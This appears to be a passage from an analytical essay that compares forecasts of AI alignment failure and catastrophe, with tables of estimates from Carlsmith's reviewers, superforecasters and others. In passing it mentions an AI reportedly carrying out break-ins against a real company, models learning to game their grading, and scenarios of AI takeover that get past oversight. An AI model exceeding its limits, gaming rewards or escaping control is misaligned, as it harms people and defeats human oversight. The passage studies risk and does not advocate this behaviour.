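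A model that gives the right answer in conversation may act differently when it has a task to finish. Mythos 5 could presumably have explained why attacking a real company is wrong. GPT-4o's refusal is therefore good evidence that it understood the moral objection, but weak evidence about what it would do. The break-ins do fit Thorstad's distinction in another way, because Mythos 5 did serious harm without trying to gain lasting power.

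Thorstad's argument can make a large difference to *p*. If an AI has a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned in some way, and one misaligned AI in ten would take over if it could, the failure rate is 9 per cent. If nine in ten would, it is 81 per cent. Thorstad shows that pessimists need a separate argument for the higher figure. He claims only that the leading arguments for extreme power-seeking fail, not that the lower figure is right. A forecaster who agrees with him should return to the failure rate they would have given without those arguments.

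### Between the extremes

Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a 40 per cent chance that alignment is much harder and, if so, a 65 per cent chance that misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage. Multiplying these gives 26 per cent, the closest thing in the report to a failure rate, but that figure covers every system before 2070, and some of them could do that much damage without being able to take over.

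In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says his total is lower because he gives more weight to good outcomes on many separate questions. He thinks alignment may be easy, AI may improve gradually, a decisive advantage may be hard to get, people may correct their mistakes, or thinking of AI as a planner may be a mistake. Soares gives over 90 per cent to the pessimistic answer on many of these questions. Carlsmith later raised his estimate of doom from 5 to more than 10 per cent. If that rise came entirely from the difficulty of alignment, his 40 per cent for that difficulty would have risen to at least 78, but the rise could equally have come from several small changes.

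Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated in 2026 that the risk of human extinction within a decade is above 10 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported the estimate in September. It covers a narrow kind of doom, since it excludes a permanent loss of control that people survive. If he means extinction by misaligned AI, he must also think that the chance of a failed alignment attempt within the decade is above 10 per cent.

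Christiano spoke more urgently in November 2026, when he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He gave no percentage, but a commenter on Harms's post attributes to him an older estimate of a 20 per cent chance of extinction within ten years of powerful AI. The two statements can't show how far he has changed his mind, because an AI could take over without killing everyone and the two periods start at different times.

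Of these forecasters, only the commenter from the AI Futures Project starts with a failure rate for other difficult first attempts. The table gives each person's view, with a blank where they don't state one.

| Who | Event | Starting point | Carry-over from weaker AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Doom, if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods | | Too little to rely on | No percentage; Harms guesses 99% for Yudkowsky |
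| Soares, 2021 | Doom by 2070 | | Needs time and some mastery of the AI's internals | 77% |
| AI Futures Project commenter, 2026 | Failure, if companies race ahead | One third | Weakened by many practical differences | 80–90% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Takeover within three years | | | "High risk" |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Doom (extinction only) within a decade | | | Above 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | Doom by 2070 | | Years of relevant data | 5%, then above 10% |
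| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025 | Failure | Outside view at each step | Most lessons hold | 9% |
| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025 | Doom | Outside view at each step | Most lessons hold | 2.6% |
| Belrose and Pope, 2023 | Doom, leaving out misuse | Human history | Each generation helps control the next | About 1% |
| Thorstad, 2026 | Failure | | | |

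## How much the risk of catastrophe depends on this number

The failure rate is only one of the things that determine the risk of doom. Somebody also has to make a critical attempt, and a failed attempt has to end in doom. For a single attempt,

P(doom) = P(attempt) × *p* × P(doom, given a failed attempt)

Setting *p* to 100 per cent in this formula gives the highest risk of doom that the other two factors allow. If there is an 80 per cent chance of an attempt and a 50 per cent chance that a failed one ends in doom, that maximum is 40 per cent, and each percentage point of *p* adds 0.4 points to the risk. The risk of doom can therefore be low even when *p* is high, but it can't exceed *p*, at least for a single attempt.

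Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of six steps to get about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. One of the six is 40 per cent, for the difficulty of alignment. Raising it to 100 per cent would increase his estimate only to 13 per cent, but lowering it to 4 per cent would reduce the estimate to 0.5 per cent.

If he were also certain of his next step, that misaligned systems would seek power and do enormous damage, his estimate of the risk of catastrophe would still be only 20 per cent. The other 80 per cent would cover the possibilities that AI arrives after 2070, that incentives to build it are weak, that people contain the damage, or that disempowerment is not a catastrophe.

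Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps together and got results from about 1 to 40 per cent. Even his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. Changing only the difficulty of alignment cannot produce results in the upper part of the 1 to 40 per cent range.

### Exchanging failure rates

Bentham's Bulldog estimates the probability of doom at 2.6 per cent, and Soares estimates it at 77 per cent. We can estimate how much the failure rate contributes to this difference by swapping their failure rates, treating Soares's 95 per cent for the difficulty of alignment as his failure rate.

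| Failure rate | With Bentham's Bulldog's other factors | With Soares's other factors |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 2.6% | 7% |
| 95% | 27% | 77% |
| 100% | 29% | 81% |

Soares's estimate of the probability of doom is about 30 times the optimist's. His estimate of the alignment failure rate is 10.6 times as high, and his other factors together are 2.8 times as high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about alignment, but someone who accepted Soares's failure rate and kept the optimist's other views would still expect humanity to survive.

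Ratios are more useful here than percentage points because they are the same whichever factors are changed first. Changing Bentham's Bulldog's failure rate first adds about 25 points to the risk of catastrophe, and changing his other factors then adds about 50. In the opposite order, the other factors add only 5 points and the failure rate adds 69.

The exchange is only approximate because the two men were estimating different events. Soares's 95 per cent is about how hard alignment is, not how often it fails. His total covers only the period up to 2070, while Bentham's Bulldog sets no deadline.

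The other factors might change along with the failure rate. If Bentham's Bulldog came to expect failure 95 per cent of the time because AI is good at hiding its motives, he should also expect fewer frightening near misses. Suppose he lowered the chance of a shutdown after a near miss from 60 per cent to 20, and the chance that the AI is unable to defeat humanity from 20 per cent to 5. His estimate of doom would then be 65 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if he changed only the failure rate.

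Soares's estimate could change in a similar way. If he thought alignment was hard in only 9 per cent of cases, he might also be more confident that people could handle the hard ones. Lowering his last step from 95 to 50 per cent would reduce his probability of doom from 7 per cent to 4. He also says, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, that he would give humanity much better odds if AGI came after 2070. If the factors move together like this, swapping only the failure rate understates how much the risk depends on it.

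### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagree

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy estimated the probabilities of some or all of its steps. Their estimates range from 0.1 per cent (Thorstad) to 95 per cent (Soares) that alignment is difficult, and from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent for doom by 2070.

The last two columns of the table compare each person's product with Carlsmith's. The first of these shows how many times higher (×) or lower (÷) the product is because of the difficulty of alignment, and the second shows the same for all the other steps.

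| Reviewer | Difficulty of alignment | Doom by 2070 | Effect of this step | Effect of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.00002% | ÷400 | ÷580 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% | ÷2.7 | ÷4.8 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.5% | none | ÷10 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 2% | ×2 | ÷4.5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% | ×1.25 | ÷1.8 |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 9% | ×1.75 | none |
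| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 12% | ×1.6 | ×1.4 |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 30% | ×1.9 | ×3.1 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% | ×1.9 | ×4.5 |
| Nate Soares | 95% | over 77% | ×2.7 | ×6.2 |

Soares gave only three probabilities, so his row uses Carlsmith's three-step version. Kokotajlo's steps multiply to 44 per cent, but he put the total at 65 per cent, partly because he worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. The table leaves out an anonymous computer scientist, who gave no figure for alignment, and David Wallace, who gave none for the last step. Wallace's 30 per cent for alignment is close to Carlsmith's, but his estimate for doom is only 2 per cent, mainly because he gives powerful planning AI a 10 per cent chance of being possible by 2070.

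Because each estimate multiplies the probabilities of several steps, we can measure the gap between two estimates in doublings. Lifland's estimate is about 2.5 doublings above Carlsmith's, and 0.9 of those, or slightly more than a third, come from their disagreement about how hard alignment is. Disagreement about the difficulty of alignment also accounts for about a third of Soares's gap from Carlsmith and slightly less than a third of Kokotajlo's. For all three, the largest part of the gap comes from what they expect to happen after alignment goes wrong. For example, Carlsmith thinks misaligned systems that have already done enormous damage would go on to disempower humanity 40 per cent of the time, while Lifland thinks they would 80 per cent of the time and Kokotajlo 95.

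Nanda is the only reviewer for whom alignment accounts for the whole difference from Carlsmith's total, and only because his two other disagreements happen to cancel almost exactly. He gives lower odds than Carlsmith that people will have strong incentives to build such AI, and higher odds that serious failures will lead to disempowerment. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, agrees with Carlsmith about alignment but gets a total only a tenth as large. He expects AI later, thinks people could correct failures fairly easily, and gives even odds that permanently losing control would be a catastrophe, since the AIs' values might be only slightly wrong.

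The software engineer's answers show why it matters which steps we count as the failure rate. The engineer gives an 80 per cent chance that alignment is hard, but only a 10 per cent chance of serious failures if it is, because the engineer expects warning signs and feedback to prevent them. If we count both steps, the engineer's failure rate is 8 per cent, which is more optimistic than Carlsmith's 26 per cent. Counted this way, the failure rate accounts for about half of the gap between Lifland's risk estimate and Carlsmith's, and slightly less than half of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Carlsmith's.

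If Thorstad became certain that alignment is hard, his estimate of the probability of doom would rise a thousandfold, but only to 0.02 per cent. It would stay that low mostly because he thinks serious failures have only a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to permanent disempowerment.

### The superforecasters

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, to estimate the probabilities of the same six steps. Their combined answers were more pessimistic than Carlsmith's on every step up to the difficulty of alignment and much more optimistic on every step after it.

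| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned systems do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

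The superforecasters' estimates for the individual steps multiply to 0.2 per cent, while their overall estimate is 1 per cent. The two can differ because combined answers from many people need not multiply to their combined total. If the superforecasters became certain that alignment is hard and changed nothing else, their 1 per cent would rise to less than 2 per cent. If they instead kept their estimates for the first three steps and accepted Carlsmith's for the last three, the product would be 10 per cent, twice his own.

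They also gave a 6 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. This figure is higher partly because of the later deadline and the assumption that AGI exists.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people considering the risk lower than he does. These are fair reasons for caution, but the superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that alignment is hard, so their view of alignment was not the main reason their estimate of the risk was lower.

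Some other superforecasts provide very little evidence about *p*. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 per cent and of extinction from AI by then at 0.0001 per cent. Anyone who expected no critical attempt before 2030 would give a tiny figure, however likely they thought it was that alignment would fail. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that generalist forecasters and experts in the tournament disagreed widely about such risks.

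### When failure is nearly certain

If doom is already likely, raising the failure rate from 90 to 99 per cent can't make it much more likely, but it can make survival far less likely. Writing *c* for the ceiling,

P(survival) = (1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *p*)

Here 1 − *c* is the chance that something other than successful alignment saves humanity, and *c*(1 − *p*) is the chance that humanity has to rely on alignment and it works.

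| Ceiling | Survival if *p* is 90% | Survival if *p* is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, nothing else can save humanity | 10% | 1% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 6% |
| 81%, Soares's other factors | 27% | 20% |
| 29%, Bentham's Bulldog's other factors | 74% | 71% |

The chance of survival falls tenfold only in the top row. Even a 5 per cent chance of being saved in some other way limits the fall to a factor of about 2.4. So whether *p* is 90 or 99 per cent matters a great deal to someone who is sure that an attempt will happen and that failure would be fatal. It matters much less to someone who thinks a permanent ban has a 50 per cent chance, because the chance of survival would fall only from 55 to 50.5 per cent.

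"Tenfold" can also exaggerate the stakes, because it multiplies a small number. Reducing *p* from 99 to 90 per cent lowers the risk of doom by the same number of percentage points as reducing it from 19 to 10, so the two reductions are worth the same to a person choosing what to work on. The first is harder to achieve, though, because the odds of success have to improve elevenfold, compared with about twofold for the second.

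### More than one critical attempt

People may have to succeed more than once. If *n* critical attempts each fail with probability *p*, independently of one another, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose AI passes through six levels of capability, each so different from the last that deploying it is a new critical attempt.

| Failure rate per attempt | At least one failure in 6 | At least one failure in 20 |
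|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 18% |
| 5% | 26% | 64% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% |
| 20% | 74% | 99% |

To keep the total risk over six levels below 5 per cent, each attempt would need a failure rate of no more than about 0.85 per cent. If other safeguards stopped half of the failures at each level from ending in doom, a 5 per cent failure rate at each of the six levels would give a 14 per cent chance of doom instead of 26 per cent.

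Cappelen and colleagues make this a central reason for doubting that people can oversee misaligned AI for thousands of years. Every safety technique they consider depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, so some risk always remains. A risk of one in a thousand per year, if independent from year to year, compounds to 95 per cent over 3,000 years. They accept that AI could help make AI safer, but they expect safer and more dangerous periods to alternate, and enough dangerous periods would eventually be fatal. They also see no natural stopping point, since developers whose systems are safe will go on to build more powerful ones.

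Whether small risks add up to a large one depends on how fast they shrink. Suppose the failure rate is 5 per cent at the first level and halves at each level after that, because each generation of aligned AI helps align the next. The total risk of failure is then 9.5 per cent over six levels, and it stays below 10 per cent however many levels follow. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to expect occasional setbacks, but no reason to think they must stay equally dangerous for thousands of years.

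The total is also lower if attempts tend to succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that alignment is hard, in which case each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and that otherwise attempts never fail. The first attempt still has a 5 per cent chance of failing, but the chance of at least one failure in six is 10 per cent, compared with 26 per cent if the attempts were independent. Success at the first level would also be strong evidence that later attempts will succeed. A forecaster who uses the formula for independent attempts is assuming that each level brings new problems.

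### Alignment as one of four safeguards

Cappelen and colleagues describe a moderate optimist who gives scientific obstacles, a ban, alignment and oversight each a 50 per cent chance of preventing destruction, which leaves a risk of about 6 per cent. Raising the chance that alignment works to 75 per cent would halve that risk, but so would the same increase for oversight or a ban.

Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that scientific obstacles or a ban will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, alignment and oversight together have to succeed three quarters of the time in the remaining cases. They would if alignment worked half the time and oversight prevented catastrophe in half of the cases where alignment failed. Cappelen and colleagues present the three-quarters requirement as demanding for optimists. I agree, but optimists can meet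 it without believing that alignment will probably work.

Improving one safeguard can weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety work reduces the moderate optimist's chance of failed alignment from 50 to 40 per cent but also reduces the chance of a ban from 50 to 30 per cent. The risk of destruction would rise from about 6 to 7 per cent, even though *p* had fallen. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing any particular accident may hardly affect the chance of a ban, and it avoids the harm the accident would have done.

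Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the moderate optimist's 6 per cent is too low because the safeguards depend on one another. The best way to oversee a very powerful AI is probably to use other AIs, which works only if those AIs are aligned. Grossi supposes that half of the 50 per cent chance of successful oversight comes from this method. Once alignment has failed, oversight has only a 25 per cent chance of working, and the risk of destruction rises to 9.4 per cent. If a further part of oversight's chance comes from banning dangerous research, which will also have failed by then, the risk is 10.4 per cent.

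The multiplication was already correct, because Cappelen and colleagues ask for the chance that oversight works *after* alignment has failed. Grossi argues that people who fall back on 50 per cent for each safeguard are not really estimating that chance. He admits that his own figures rely on spreading probability evenly over the possibilities, which is a controversial rule. But he is right that failed alignment makes oversight less likely to work, so the risk of catastrophe depends more heavily on the alignment failure rate.

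A failed ban could do the same. Grossi draws a comparison with nuclear power, where accidents discouraged research and arguably left the world with older, less safe reactors. If a ban cut off funding for AI research and somebody built a powerful AI anyway, the methods for aligning and overseeing it might be out of date.

Grossi is less convincing about ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Adding one with a 50 per cent chance of working halves the risk from 6.25 per cent to about 3.1. If it turned out to be four separate ways, each with a 50 per cent chance, the risk would be 0.4 per cent. He infers that we can't sensibly put a number, or even a range, on the risk. But a forecaster who gives unknown ways of surviving a 50 per cent chance in total has no reason to raise that total after dividing them into four. The forecaster also has to allow for unknown dangers, which raise the risk.

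### Distributions instead of single numbers

Every calculation so far has used a single number for each factor, although nobody knows any of the factors precisely. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a Future Fund essay contest, argues that using single numbers makes the risk look too high. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online AI risk forums, 14 of whom called themselves experts, about a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumes somebody builds AGI. Multiplying typical answers gave an 18.7 per cent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

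Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer for each step at random, multiply the answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and around 5 per cent were 50 per cent or higher. Bates summarised the results with a single figure of 1.6 per cent.

When the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, low estimates affect the result more than high ones do, so one very optimistic estimate is enough to make the whole chain unlikely. Four steps at 60 per cent and one at 10 per cent multiply to 1.3 per cent, and a sixth step at 100 per cent leaves that figure unchanged.

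But if the factors are independent, replacing each with a range of values that has the same average leaves the average of their product unchanged, so uncertainty alone doesn't lower the overall risk. Most of the fall to 1.6 per cent comes from two choices Bates made, and commenters objected to both.

Bates combined different people's answers as if they were unrelated. Suppose one forecaster gives 10 per cent to each of six steps, for a total of one in a million, and another gives 99 per cent to each, for a total of 94 per cent. Someone who trusts both equally should put the risk at about 47 per cent. Picking each step's answer at random from one or the other gives an average of only 2.6 per cent, because it mostly produces mixtures that neither forecaster believes. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own answers, the average rose from about 10 to about 17 per cent. Bates considered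 this difference tolerable when people disagree by factors of ten or more.

The other was to summarise the results with the *geometric mean of the odds* instead of the ordinary average. This method multiplies the odds together and takes a root. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk is 0.01 per cent and an even chance that it is 50 per cent. The chance of catastrophe is then 25 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1 per cent. The method has a good record for combining several forecasters' opinions of the same event. But Bates described the simulated results as different worlds we might be living in, and the chance of catastrophe across possible worlds is the ordinary average, which for this simulation is a little under 10 per cent.

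Bates replied that arguing over the best single figure misses the essay's purpose, which is to look at the whole spread. This is reasonable, since a funder might prepare differently for a risk that is either very low or very high than for one known to be moderate. But the simulation shows how much 42 people disagreed, which may be quite different from how much the true risk could vary.

Using distributions instead of single estimates changes the average risk when the factors are related. Suppose we are equally likely to live in an easy world or a hard one. In the easy world, *p* is 10 per cent and a failed attempt ends in doom 20 per cent of the time. In the hard world, the figures are 90 and 80 per cent. Each factor averages 50 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives a 25 per cent risk of doom from an attempt. Calculating the risk in each world separately gives 2 per cent and 72 per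 cent, for an average of 37 per cent.

The survey also suggests that better information would help most on the question of whether people could contain a misbehaving AI, a step that comes after alignment has failed. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance of failing to contain it at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. This difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk of catastrophe.
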